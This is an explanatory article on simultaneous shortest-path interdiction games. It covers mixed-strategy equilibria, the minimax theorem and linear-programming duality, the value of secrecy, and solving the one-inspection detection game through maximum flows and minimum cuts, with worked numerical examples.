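# Simultaneous shortest-path interdiction games

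## What is a simultaneous shortest-path interdiction game?

A simultaneous shortest-path interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players on a network. The traveller chooses a route from an origin to a destination, aiming to get there cheaply or unnoticed. The interdictor chooses places on the network to inspect, block or delay. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and logistics, studies these games. The definition of a solution comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

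The network consists of points, called nodes, and directed links between them, called arcs. On a road map, the nodes are towns and junctions, and an arc is a stretch of road in one direction. A path is a sequence of arcs from the origin to the destination, and its length is the sum of its arcs' lengths. Length can measure distance, time, fuel, money or any other quantity that adds up along the path. The interdictor has a budget that limits which arcs an attack can include. In the simplest games, the budget is a maximum number of arcs. In others, attacking each arc takes a specific amount of a resource, and the budget limits the total. For example, a bridge may take more explosives to destroy than a farm track.

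Both players know the map, the lengths, the harm an attack does and the budget. The traveller commits to a whole path before setting out, and the interdictor's attack stays in place until the journey is over, so neither player reacts to anything on the way. In pursuit games, by contrast, the pursuer physically tracks a moving evader, as Černý, Iyengar and Kroer note in *Contested Route Planning* (2025).

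Researchers also call the interdictor a detector, tester, demon, attacker or Red, and the traveller an evader, smuggler, router or Blue. Either player can be the adversary. Holzmann (2019), in *Network Interdiction under Uncertainty*, traces interdiction models to the 1960s, when strategists worried about how an enemy such as the Soviet Union might attack road and railway networks. In more recent applications, the interdictor is a public body and the travellers are smugglers or traffickers.

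### When the traveller can see the attack

Most of the literature deals with a sequential game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. A standard treatment is *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* by Eitan Israeli and Kevin Wood (2002). The interdictor attacks in the open, and each attack adds a known amount to the length of an arc. The traveller looks at the damage and takes the shortest path that remains. Knowing this, the interdictor picks the attack that makes the shortest remaining path as long as possible:

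max over attacks *x*, min over paths *P*, of Σ (*c*ₐ + *d*ₐ*x*ₐ), summed over the arcs *a* on *P*

Here *c*ₐ is the ordinary length of arc *a*, *d*ₐ is the delay an attack adds, and *x*ₐ is 1 if the interdictor attacks the arc and 0 if not.

Israeli and Wood's method, as Nehme (2009) describes it in *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction*, alternates between two smaller problems. The first is to find the attack that makes the shortest path on a short list of paths as long as possible. The second is to find the traveller's shortest path on the whole map under that attack, which is then added to the list. The length found in the first problem is an upper bound on what the interdictor can achieve, since the traveller can also use paths that aren't on the list. The length found in the second is what the attack actually achieves. When the two lengths are equal, the attack is optimal.

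The difficulty depends on the kind of attack. According to the review in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026), Fulkerson and Harding showed in 1977 that network-flow techniques suffice when the interdictor can lengthen arcs by continuous amounts. With all-or-nothing attacks, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The sequential form, in which the evader sees every attack before choosing a path, remains common. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), for instance, uses this form, although its evader has only an estimate of the lengths.

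A traveller who sees an attack before choosing a route can avoid it. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin (2013), in *On the power of randomization in network interdiction*, aimed to strengthen the interdictor by removing this advantage. Their interdictor chooses the attack at random, and the opponent, who is sending a flow of goods through the network, knows the probabilities but not which attack was chosen. Holzmann and Smith (2021), in *The Shortest Path Interdiction Problem with Randomized Interdiction Strategies*, studied the same change for a traveller who takes a single path.

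A small example in Holzmann's dissertation shows how much an interdictor can gain by randomizing. The network has a direct arc of length 3.9 and two detours of lengths 4.5 and 5.7. The interdictor has two attacks and may use both on the same arc. If the traveller sees the attacks before choosing a path, the interdictor does best by attacking the direct arc once and the shorter detour once, which leaves a shortest path of length 4.8. If the interdictor instead chooses the target of each attack at random, with about even odds of hitting the direct arc each time, the shortest expected path length is 5.4285, about 13 per cent longer with the same number of attacks. In a simultaneous game the traveller isn't told the odds either, and has to work them out.

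### Capture or delay

What the players are fighting over differs from model to model, and the choice has large consequences for the mathematics.

In a detection model, the payoff is the probability that the interdictor catches the evader. Path length doesn't affect the payoff, so an evader will drive an extra day to lower the risk slightly. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) gave the interdictor a single inspection point, which detects a passing evader with a known probability. Their interdictor represents the American and allied forces that were trying to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

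In Nehme's model, an interdictor installs radiation detectors at border crossings to catch smugglers of nuclear material. A smuggler has some probability of crossing each arc undetected, which is lower where there is a detector, and these probabilities multiply along the path. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a smuggler who knows where the detectors are can find the safest route with an ordinary shortest-path calculation. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) applies the detection idea to city streets, where a defender guards some of the roads and an adversary, called the "attacker", picks a path to travel.

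In a delay model the traveller always arrives. The payoff is the length of the path plus a penalty for each attacked arc on it, which Černý and colleagues write as

*u*(*f*, *y*) = Σ [*T*(*e*)*f*(*e*) + *P*(*e*)*f*(*e*)*y*(*e*)], summed over all arcs *e*

where *T* is the ordinary cost of an arc, *P* is the penalty, *f*(*e*) is 1 if the path uses the arc, and *y*(*e*) is 1 if the interdictor has attacked it. Penalties accumulate: three attacked arcs cost three penalties, whereas an inspector needs to catch a smuggler only once. The penalty can stand for hours lost at a broken bridge. In military use it often reflects the chance of losing the vehicle, and then somebody has to decide how many minutes that chance is worth before the two can go into one sum.

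Some delay models have no real enemy. *A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks* (Bell, 2000) is written for engineers who often lack data on how delays vary from link to link. It replaces the missing data with an imaginary "evil entity" that chooses the state of the roads to make trips as costly as possible. The result measures how the network performs for extremely pessimistic users, which Bell recommends as a basis for cautious design. *The use of game theory to measure the vulnerability of stochastic networks* (Bell, 2003) gives every link a normal cost and a failed cost, and lets a "virtual network tester" fail one link, to find the links whose failure would do the most harm.

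Černý and colleagues had a real enemy in mind when they developed their model with the U.S. Office of Naval Research. They meant it mainly for routing individual supply vehicles through contested territory and wanted it to run on handheld devices.

### Two routes and one attack

A map with two routes is enough to show what a solution looks like. One route has length 10 and the other has length 12. The interdictor can attack one of them, and an attack adds 6. Each player has two pure strategies, a pure strategy being one definite choice. The payoff is the length that the traveller ends up with:

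| | Interdictor attacks the short route | Interdictor attacks the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller takes the short route | 16 | 10 |
| Traveller takes the long route | 12 | 18 |

The game is zero-sum: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a single table serves for both.

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. If the interdictor attacks the short route, the traveller's best response is the long route, at 12 instead of 16. But if the traveller takes the long route, the interdictor's best response is to attack it, for 18 instead of 12. The traveller then prefers the short route, and the interdictor again prefers to attack it. This cycle passes through all four cells of the table, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the same problem with a fugitive,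 three bridges and an armed pursuer on the far bank. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive has for choosing a particular bridge, and wait there.

The way out is to choose by lot. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Suppose that the interdictor attacks the short route with probability *p*. The traveller then faces these expected lengths:

- short route: 10 + 6*p*
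- long route: 12 + 6(1 − *p*) = 18 − 6*p*

The traveller will take the route with the smaller expected length, so the interdictor wants to make that length as large as possible. One route's expected length rises with *p* and the other's falls, so the best *p* makes them equal. Setting 10 + 6*p* equal to 18 − 6*p* gives *p* = 2/3, and both routes then have an expected length of 14. Choosing *p* = 1/2 would be worse for the interdictor, because the traveller would take the short route, with an expected length of only 13.

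The traveller's calculation runs the same way. If the traveller takes the short route with probability *q*, the interdictor can expect these lengths:

- from attacking the short route: 16*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 12 + 4*q*
- from attacking the long route: 10*q* + 18(1 − *q*) = 18 − 8*q*

The traveller wants the larger of these to be as small as possible. They cross at *q* = 1/2, where both are again 14.

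These two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, the expected payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game. Here the value is 14, which is an average: a third of journeys have length 12, a third have length 16, a sixth have length 10 and a sixth have length 18.

The interdictor can reveal the probabilities of the draw but must keep its outcome secret. A traveller who learns that the interdictor attacks the short route two times in three still expects a length of 14 on either road. The minimax theorem extends this property to every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Seeing the attack itself would help the traveller, because the interdictor could then force a length of no more than 12.

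The traveller splits evenly between the shorter and the longer road because a correct guess by the interdictor adds the same 6 on both, so only even odds leave the interdictor with nothing to gain from favouring either. The difference in length affects the interdictor's odds instead. For routes of length *a* and *b*, with *b* the longer, and a penalty *d* on either, the same algebra gives *p* = 1/2 + (*b* − *a*)/2*d*, *q* = 1/2 and a value of (*a* + *b* + *d*)/2.

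This holds only while the difference in length is smaller than the penalty. If the long route had length 17, the traveller would take the short one even if it were certain to be attacked, because its length would then be only 16, and the interdictor would attack it every time. That pair of pure strategies is stable, so neither player needs to randomise. Washburn (2006), in *Continuous Network Interdiction*, therefore writes that optimal strategies are "typically" mixed when neither side knows the other's action.

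Adding a third route of length 30 to the same map affects the delay and detection models differently. In the delay model it changes nothing, because a traveller who can expect 14 on the other routes won't take one of length 30, so the interdictor can ignore it. In the detection model, the payoff is the probability of capture, and a single inspector always catches a traveller on the inspected route. The traveller is caught half the time with two routes and a third of the time with three, however long the third route is, because the inspector has to cover it as well.

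These probabilities are easiest to interpret when the journey repeats. A convoy that takes the best fixed route every day is predictable and easy to target, which is Černý and colleagues' main reason for randomising. Washburn points out that the usual models then rely on an unstated assumption that something such as the daily cycle separates the attempts and makes them independent.

With only two routes, the payoff table is small enough to solve by hand, but the table for even a modest network is too large. Suppose the journey has 20 stages, with a choice of two parallel roads at each. The network has only 40 arcs but 1,048,576 paths, and an interdictor who can attack five arcs can choose them in 658,008 ways. The payoff table would have about 690 billion entries, so any practical method has to find the equilibrium without writing the table out.

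## Does an equilibrium always exist, and does it matter who moves first?

A simultaneous shortest-path interdiction game that is zero-sum always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, though the size of the payoff table affects how hard it is to find. A network has finitely many arcs, so the interdictor has finitely many sets of arcs to attack, and the traveller has finitely many paths that don't go in circles. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees an equilibrium in any zero-sum game where both players have finitely many pure strategies. Černý and colleagues rely on it for their road-network game, where each player has exponentially many pure strategies.

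### The minimax theorem

Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length that results when the interdictor makes attack *i* and the traveller takes path *j*. Let *y*ᵢ be the probability of attack *i* and *x*ⱼ the probability of path *j*. The expected length is the sum of *y*ᵢ*L*(*i*, *j*)*x*ⱼ over all pairs of attacks and paths, and the theorem states that

min over *x*, max over *y*, of Σ *y*ᵢ*L*(*i*, *j*)*x*ⱼ = max over *y*, min over *x*, of Σ *y*ᵢ*L*(*i*, *j*)*x*ⱼ

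On the left, the traveller chooses the path probabilities first and the interdictor responds. On the right, the interdictor goes first. Both orders give the same number, which is the value of the game.

The standard proof, which von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, sets out in a few lines, also gives a way to compute the strategies. It uses linear programs, which are problems of making a weighted sum of variables as large or as small as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. The traveller looks for the lowest number *v* such that the expected length is at most *v* whatever the interdictor does. Only the pure attacks need checking: the expected length under a random attack is an average of the expected lengths under pure attacks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The traveller's program is therefore:

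minimise *v*, subject to Σⱼ *L*(*i*, *j*)*x*ⱼ ≤ *v* for every attack *i*, Σⱼ *x*ⱼ = 1 and every *x*ⱼ ≥ 0

The interdictor looks for the highest length *u* that an attack strategy can guarantee on every path:

maximise *u*, subject to Σᵢ *L*(*i*, *j*)*y*ᵢ ≥ *u* for every path *j*, Σᵢ *y*ᵢ = 1 and every *y*ᵢ ≥ 0

These programs are duals of each other, meaning that each constraint in one corresponds to a variable in the other. Multiplying the traveller's constraints by the *y*ᵢ and adding them up shows that the expected length is at most *v*. Multiplying the interdictor's constraints by the *x*ⱼ and adding them up shows that it is at least *u*. So

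*u* ≤ Σ *y*ᵢ*L*(*i*, *j*)*x*ⱼ ≤ *v*

and the interdictor can never guarantee more than the traveller can hold the length to. The strong duality theorem of linear programming closes the gap. If some choice of variables satisfies the constraints of each program, then the best *u* equals the best *v*. Here any probabilities will do, with *v* large enough and *u* small enough, so the theorem applies.

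The optimal *x* and *y* form an equilibrium. The expected length lies between *u* and *v*, which are equal, so it equals both. The traveller can't lower it by switching paths, because every path has an expected length of at least *u* under *y*. The interdictor can't raise it by switching attacks, because no attack gives an expected length above *v* under *x*.

In the game with two routes of lengths 10 and 12 and one attack that adds 6, the traveller takes the short route with probability *q* and wants the smallest *v* that is at least 12 + 4*q* and at least 18 − 8*q*. Two-thirds of the first expression plus one-third of the second is

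(2/3)(12 + 4*q*) + (1/3)(18 − 8*q*) = 14

The *q* cancels, so no choice of *q* can bring *v* below 14, and *v* can reach 14 when *q* = 1/2. The weights that cancel *q*, 2/3 and 1/3, are the interdictor's equilibrium probabilities. Similarly, in the interdictor's program, weights of one half each on 10 + 6*p* and 18 − 6*p* cancel *p* and leave 14, and these weights are the traveller's equilibrium probabilities. Linear programming software normally reports the weights with the solution, so solving either program gives both players' strategies, as Nehme notes.

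Von Neumann's minimax theorem is older than linear programming. When George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with what Dantzig called an "eye-popping" lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality and the minimax theorem were equivalent. Interdiction games need only the step from duality to the minimax theorem. According to von Stengel, this step is easy, but Dantzig's classic derivation of duality from the minimax theorem needs an extra assumption, and a complete proof came much later.

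A game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value. Each program contains only one player's probabilities, so any optimal *x* forms an equilibrium with any optimal *y*, and the players don't have to coordinate their choices. An equilibrium can also use very few of a player's options. In an example from Nehme, an interdictor has 20 detectors for 100 border checkpoints and can place them in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways. A general property of linear programs implies that some optimal strategy mixes at most 100 of these placements, because a smuggler has only 100 checkpoints to choose from, but finding those placements is hard.

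### What a player loses by moving first

Suppose now that one player has to announce a pure strategy and the other replies to it. Let *i*′ be the best attack for the interdictor to announce and *j*′ the best path for the traveller to announce. Then

max over *i*, min over *j*, of *L*(*i*, *j*) = min over *j* of *L*(*i*′, *j*) ≤ *L*(*i*′, *j*′)

*L*(*i*′, *j*′) ≤ max over *i* of *L*(*i*, *j*′) = min over *j*, max over *i*, of *L*(*i*, *j*)

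In a zero-sum game, no player gains by announcing a move first. The interdictor gets the max-min by announcing first and the min-max when the traveller announces first, so the max-min never exceeds the min-max.

On the two-route map, if the interdictor moves first and attacks the short route, the traveller takes the long one, and the path length is 12. If the interdictor attacked the long route instead, the traveller would take the short one, and the length would be only 10. If the traveller moves first and announces the short route, the interdictor attacks it, and the length is 16. Announcing the long route would be worse for the traveller, with a length of 18.

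| What the players know when they choose | Expected length |
|---|---|
| The traveller sees the attack | 12 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 14 |
| The interdictor sees the path | 16 |

With routes of length *a* < *b* and a penalty *d* > *b* − *a*, the three results are *b*, (*a* + *b* + *d*)/2 and *a* + *d*. The result of the hidden game is halfway between the other two, so secrecy is worth the same to each player, though this equality is peculiar to this small game. If *d* is smaller than *b* − *a*, all three results are *a* + *d*, and secrecy is worth nothing to either player.

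### Seeing the move and knowing the odds

As the two-route game showed, a player who knows the odds of the opponent's draw but not its outcome gains nothing if the opponent's strategy is optimal. This is because each player's linear program already allows for the opponent's best response. The interdictor gets the full value of the game even when the traveller answers the probabilities *y* with the best possible path, and the same kind of guarantee holds for the traveller. Knowing the odds helps only when the opponent makes a mistake. If the interdictor wrongly uses even odds, a traveller who knows this can reduce the expected length to 13, while one who keeps to the equilibrium strategy still gets 14.

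Seeing the outcome of the other side's draw never hurts the observer, and it means the other side gains nothing by randomising and may lose. Suppose the interdictor attacks the short route with the equilibrium probability of 2/3, but the traveller sees the attack before leaving. The traveller then takes the long route two times in three, for 12, and the short route one time in three, for 10. The average is about 11.3, less than the 12 the interdictor would get by attacking the short route every time. If the traveller instead picks between the routes with even odds while the interdictor watches, the traveller gets 16 or 18, an average of 17, and would do better to take the short route every time for 16. An interdictor whose attacks will be visible should therefore make the best single attack, as in the sequential game.

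The rule that secrecy can't hurt holds only when the players' aims are exactly opposed. Nehme cites Zhuang and Bier's model of defence against both terrorism and natural disasters, in which the defender can sometimes do better by revealing the defences.

### Detectors in identical boxes

Nehme argues that a simultaneous model is right even when the players act at different times, if the second can't find out what the first has done. The interdictor and the traveller usually do act at different times. Border authorities, for example, install equipment months before a smuggler arrives. They can hide their choices by putting an identical black box at every checkpoint and a real detector in only some of the boxes, or by upgrading some of the existing detectors in a way that doesn't show. The smuggler may know the budget, the cost of each installation and the chance of getting past every checkpoint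 with and without a detector, as long as the locations stay secret.

Some equipment is impossible to hide, so Nehme also built a hybrid model with visible and hidden devices, each kind with its own budget. The interdictor places the visible ones first. The smuggler sees them, and the two sides then play a simultaneous game over the hidden ones. The interdictor's problem is

min over visible placements of [value of the simultaneous game that follows]

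Each checkpoint has four evasion probabilities: with neither device, with only the hidden one, with only the visible one, and with both. Either device lowers the probability and both together lower it further, but neither kind has to be better than the other. The smuggler's origin, destination and cargo can be uncertain, with known probabilities. Mathematically, the smuggler has two options at each checkpoint, an attractive one without a visible device and a less attractive one with it, and installing the visible device removes the attractive option. In one special case, the visible device is a detector and the hidden one is an upgrade that does nothing without the detector.

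Suppose a smuggler can use any of three identical crossings and gets through an unguarded one with probability 0.9. A detector, whether visible or hidden, cuts this to 0.3, and the interdictor has two detectors. If both are visible, the smuggler uses the third crossing and gets through with probability 0.9. If both are hidden, each crossing has a detector with probability 2/3, and the smuggler's chance falls to 0.5. If one is visible and one is hidden, the smuggler avoids the visible detector and has a 0.6 chance at either of the other two crossings. Hiding one detector therefore gives the interdictor three-quarters of the benefit of hiding both.

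The visible stage also makes the computation harder. Once the visible devices are in place, a game with a payoff table of moderate size can be solved as an ordinary linear program. But the choice of visible devices is binary, and no minimax theorem lets the modeller swap the order of that choice and the smuggler's reply. Nehme proves that choosing which of an opponent's options to remove before such a game is NP-hard, even when the whole payoff table is available.

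### How much randomising can gain

The two-route interdictor gains about 17 per cent by hiding the attack, getting 14 instead of 12. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* gives general limits on this gain against a different opponent, who sends goods through a network whose arcs have capacities. The interdictor destroys Γ arcs to minimise the amount that gets through. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin prove that the amount that gets through when the opponent sees the destroyed arcs is at most Γ + 1 times the expected amount when the opponent knows only the attack probabilities.

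Their example shows that the limit is tight. Goods first cross one of *K* small arcs, each of which can carry one unit, and then one of Γ + 1 large arcs with unlimited capacity. Take *K* = 1,000 and Γ = 3. If the interdictor destroys arcs openly, attacking the large ones achieves nothing, because the flow player will send everything through the one that remains. The best open attack destroys three of the small arcs, and 997 units get through. If the interdictor instead destroys three of the four large arcs at random, the flow player must divide the goods among them without knowing which one will survive. Each unit then has a one in four chance of arriving, so the expected amount is 250. As *K* grows, the ratio of the two amounts approaches 4.

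Bertsimas and colleagues also prove that this interdictor does exactly as well by randomising as by seeing the planned flow before attacking. The proof combines a minimax theorem with the fact that the flow player doesn't need to randomise, because goods are divisible. Instead of tossing a coin to choose between two routes, the flow player can send half the goods by each and do at least as well on average. A fixed, publicly announced flow can therefore be optimal.

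The result holds in two versions of the problem. In one, the flow player fixes the amount planned for each arc, and goods can change course within those amounts after the attack. In the other, the flow player assigns goods to whole paths, and any goods on a broken path are lost. The second version favours the interdictor by a factor of at most Γ. When the interdictor can destroy only one arc, the two versions coincide and a linear program solves them.

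These results don't carry over directly to a traveller who takes a single path. One vehicle can't split itself between two roads, so announcing a route puts the traveller at a disadvantage: the interdictor gets 14 by randomising and 16 by seeing the path. The limit of Γ + 1 also fails for delays. Suppose the attack in the two-route game added 600 instead of 6. An open attack would still yield only 12, because the traveller would avoid it, but a hidden one would yield (10 + 12 + 600)/2 = 311, about 26 times as much with a single attack. A larger penalty would raise the ratio further.

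### When pure strategies are enough

A zero-sum game has an equilibrium in pure strategies exactly when the max-min and the min-max over pure strategies are equal. Neither player then loses anything by announcing a move. In interdiction games the two values can happen to be equal, as on the two-route map when the penalty is small. In some kinds of game, the structure guarantees that they are equal.

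A game can have an equilibrium in pure strategies if the interdictor can divide the attack. If the interdictor on the two-route map splits the 6 units of delay, putting 4 on the short road and 2 on the long one, both roads become 14 long. The interdictor then gets the full value of the hidden game even when the attack is visible. The shares of the delay, 2/3 and 1/3, equal the probabilities of attacking each road in the hidden game. Nehme quotes the general condition, a minimax theorem by Fan. It covers games in which each player's options form a closed and bounded set that includes every blend of any two options, and in which the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. Divisible choices already have this property, and randomising gives it to all-or-nothing choices.

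A model by Powell that Nehme describes shows the same effect in defence planning. The defender divides resources among several targets, starting with the most valuable. Once the expected loss there falls to that of the second most valuable target, the defender strengthens both together, and so on until the resources run out. If the attacker values the targets as the defender does, the result is the same whether or not the attacker can see the defences.

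Tayyebi, Mitra and Sefair (2023), in *Continuous maximum capacity path interdiction problems*, study attacks on capacity instead of length. A user sends as much as possible along one path, which can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity arc, and the interdictor reduces arc capacities by any amounts that fit the budget. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It also proves that the problem can be transformed into a zero-sum game that always has a pure equilibrium.

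That result depends on the transformation. Suppose two roads have capacities of 10 and 12, and an interdictor can remove 6 units in total. The interdictor can narrow both roads to 8, which limits the user to 8 even if the user knows the plan. But a user who announces a road in advance can carry at most 6, because the interdictor can remove all 6 units from that road. If the two chose at the same time, the user would therefore still have to randomise to guarantee an average of 8.

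The other source of pure equilibria is a rule that limits the interdictor separately at each node. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2024), in *Two-person Positive Shortest Path Games Have Nash Equilibria in Pure Stationary Strategies*, let the interdictor block some of the arcs leaving each node. For example, each arc might have a blocking cost and each node its own budget. If the rules permit a set of blocks, they must also permit every subset of it, and they must never let the interdictor block every exit from a node. The traveller names a set of exits at each node that the interdictor can't block completely, rather than choosing a fixed path.

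Under these rules, a pure equilibrium exists on every finite network with two players, provided that each player has a positive cost for every arc. Each player tries to minimize their own total cost, and the two sets of costs needn't be opposed. The existence of a pure equilibrium was already a classical result for exactly opposed aims, but the extension to other costs is new. The conditions are hard to relax, as Boros and colleagues cite shortest-path games without a pure equilibrium that have three players, negative costs, or a loop that costs one of the players nothing. Their theorem also allows for an equilibrium in which the traveller circles forever, at infinite cost to both players, which can happen when each player is able to prevent arrival.

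The equilibrium is quick to compute. The algorithm builds on a version of Dijkstra's method, the standard way of finding shortest paths, and works backwards from the destination. At each node, it considers the exits in order of the remaining distance through each, shortest first, and blocks each one if the rules allow. The node's distance is the distance through the first exit that the interdictor can't add to the blocked set. For example, if the distances through three exits are 5, 7 and 9 and the interdictor can block only one, the node's distance is 7. The algorithm takes time of order |*E*|(log |*V*| + *τ*), where |*E*| is the number of arcs, |*V*| is the number of nodes, and *τ* is the longest time it takes to check whether the rules permit a given set of blocks.

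Secrecy has no value in this game, because the traveller's strategy already includes a reply to every permitted set of blocks. Boros and colleagues show that the simultaneous game is equivalent to one in which the interdictor blocks first and the traveller then picks an open arc. Suppose the interdictor on the two-route map closes one road instead of delaying it. The traveller plans to take the short road if it is open and the long one otherwise. The interdictor closes the short road, so the traveller always takes the long one, which has length 12.

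In the usual interdiction game, by contrast, the traveller commits to a whole path, and a single budget covers the whole network. The interdictor can't choose its attack at each node separately, because an attack at one node leaves less budget for the others. A traveller at a fork would then want to know where the interdictor had spent the rest of the budget, so the interdictor again benefits from hiding this.

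## How is the game solved when the interdictor can inspect one arc?

In Washburn and Wood's detection model, from *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, the interdictor inspects one arc and the traveller picks one path from an origin *s* to a destination *t*. If the path uses the inspected arc *a*, the interdictor catches the traveller with probability *p*(*a*), which both players know. The payoff is the probability of capture.

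The interdictor has only as many pure strategies as there are arcs, but there are still too many paths to list. In *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) count about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths in a network of 20 nodes with a link between every pair. Washburn and Wood avoid listing the paths by converting the game into a standard network flow problem with one variable per arc.

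### From path probabilities to a flow

Let *x*(*a*) be the probability that the interdictor inspects arc *a*, and *y*(*P*) the probability that the traveller takes path *P*. The probability of capture is

Σ *y*(*P*)*p*(*a*)*x*(*a*), summed over every path *P* and every arc *a* on it

Simple addition is correct here because the interdictor inspects only one arc at a time, so two captures can't happen on the same journey.

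Now add up the probabilities of all the paths that use arc *a*, and call the total *f*(*a*). This is the probability that the traveller passes along *a*, and the payoff becomes

Σ *p*(*a*)*x*(*a*)*f*(*a*), summed over all arcs *a*

Two traveller strategies with the same *f* on every arc have the same chance of capture against any inspection plan, so we can describe a strategy by its *f* on each arc instead of the probability of each path. In the network of 20 stages with two parallel roads at each, this takes 40 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

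An interdictor who knows *f* will inspect whichever arc has the largest *p*(*a*)*f*(*a*). The traveller therefore wants the smallest *v* for which

*p*(*a*)*f*(*a*) ≤ *v* on every arc *a*

Dividing by *p*(*a*) and by *v* gives

*f*(*a*)/*v* ≤ 1/*p*(*a*)

If *F*(*a*) = *f*(*a*)/*v* and *c*(*a*) = 1/*p*(*a*), the condition becomes *F*(*a*) ≤ *c*(*a*), which is the capacity constraint on a network flow. A flow assigns an amount to each arc so that as much enters every intermediate node as leaves it. The capacity *c*(*a*) is the most that arc *a* can carry, and the value of the flow is the total amount that travels from *s* to *t*. The rescaled probabilities *F*(*a*) form a flow because a traveller who enters an intermediate node also leaves it.

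The traveller's probabilities add up to 1, so after division by *v* the flow has value 1/*v*. Making *v* as small as possible is the same as making the flow as large as possible. The traveller's problem is now:

maximise *M*, subject to *M* units leaving *s*, inflow = outflow at every intermediate node, and 0 ≤ *F*(*a*) ≤ 1/*p*(*a*) on every arc

The argument also works in reverse. Given a flow of value *M*, the traveller divides every amount by *M* to get probabilities, and any single inspection then succeeds with probability at most 1/*M*.

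Machado and Sinotti (2004), in *Conflito em Redes*, describe the effect as congestion. Arcs with a high detection probability have a low capacity, so traffic has to spread to other arcs. An arc with *p*(*a*) = 0 gets a very large capacity. If every arc on a path has *p*(*a*) = 0, the traveller takes that path and is safe.

Machado and Sinotti mention that flow methods were already used in interdiction in the 1960s and 1970s, in models for blocking guerrilla supply routes in Vietnam. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) discusses Washburn and Wood's game alongside one by Gueye and Marbukh, in which an operator also routes a real flow. In Washburn and Wood's game, the flow only represents one traveller's probabilities.

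### The interdictor's answer is a cut

A cut is a set of arcs that contains at least one arc of every path from the origin *s* to the destination *t*. Its capacity is the sum of the capacities of its arcs. Everything that flows from *s* to *t* must cross the cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of any cut. Ford and Fulkerson proved in the 1950s that the largest flow equals the smallest cut capacity, a result known as the max-flow min-cut theorem.

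Let *C* be a minimum cut and *M* its capacity. The interdictor inspects only the arcs of *C*, each with probability

*x*(*a*) = *c*(*a*)/*M* = 1/(*p*(*a*)*M*)

These probabilities add up to 1, because the capacities in *C* add up to *M*. On every arc of the cut, *p*(*a*)*x*(*a*) = 1/*M*. Every path uses at least one of these arcs, so the interdictor catches the traveller with probability at least 1/*M* on any path. The traveller's flow strategy keeps this probability at or below 1/*M*. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1 divided by the maximum flow.

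Linear programming gives the same result. Against any inspection plan, the traveller's best response is a shortest path on a map where arc *a* has length *p*(*a*)*x*(*a*), and the interdictor wants to make that path as long as possible. Machado and Sinotti write this as a linear program, which becomes the dual of the maximum-flow problem after rescaling. A cut corresponds to lengths of 1 on its arcs and 0 on all others.

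Within the cut, the interdictor inspects an arc more often when inspection there is less likely to detect the traveller, an oddity Nehme also remarks on. If the interdictor spent equal time on two roads with detection probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the traveller would always take the second. The roads are equally risky only if the interdictor inspects the second twice as often.

The choice of cut instead favours arcs where detection is good. Suppose every path crosses one bridge, where inspection succeeds one time in ten, and then one of three roads, where it succeeds half the time. The bridge is a cut of capacity 10, and the three roads are a cut of capacity 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The interdictor does better to ignore the bridge, even though the traveller can't avoid it, and inspect one of the roads, chosen uniformly at random, which raises the capture probability from 1/10 to 1/6.

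When inspection never fails, every capacity is 1, and the minimum cut is the smallest set of arcs that separates *s* from *t*. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) covers this case. If the smallest cut has *r* arcs, the interdictor inspects each with probability 1/*r*. By Menger's theorem, there are also *r* paths from *s* to *t* that share no arc, and the traveller takes each with probability 1/*r*. Finding the cut and the paths takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of arcs.

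### A network with five arcs

Consider a network with two intermediate nodes, *a* and *b*. The traveller can take *s*-*a*-*t*, *s*-*b*-*t* or *s*-*a*-*b*-*t*. The detection probabilities, and the capacities that follow from them, are:

| Arc | Detection probability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| *s*-*a* | 1/2 | 2 |
| *s*-*b* | 1/4 | 4 |
| *a*-*b* | 1/2 | 2 |
| *a*-*t* | 1/5 | 5 |
| *b*-*t* | 1/3 | 3 |

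To find a cut, put *s* on one side of a line and *t* on the other, and place *a* and *b* on either side. The cut consists of the arcs that lead from the side of *s* to the side of *t*. There are four ways to do this:

| Nodes on the side of *s* | Arcs in the cut | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | *s*-*a*, *s*-*b* | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| *s*, *a* | *s*-*b*, *a*-*b*, *a*-*t* | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |
| *s*, *b* | *s*-*a*, *b*-*t* | 2 + 3 = 5 |
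| *s*, *a*, *b* | *a*-*t*, *b*-*t* | 5 + 3 = 8 |

The minimum cut is {*s*-*a*, *b*-*t*}, with capacity 5, so the value of the game is 1/5. The arc *a*-*b* doesn't count towards this cut because it leads from the side of *t* to the side of *s*.

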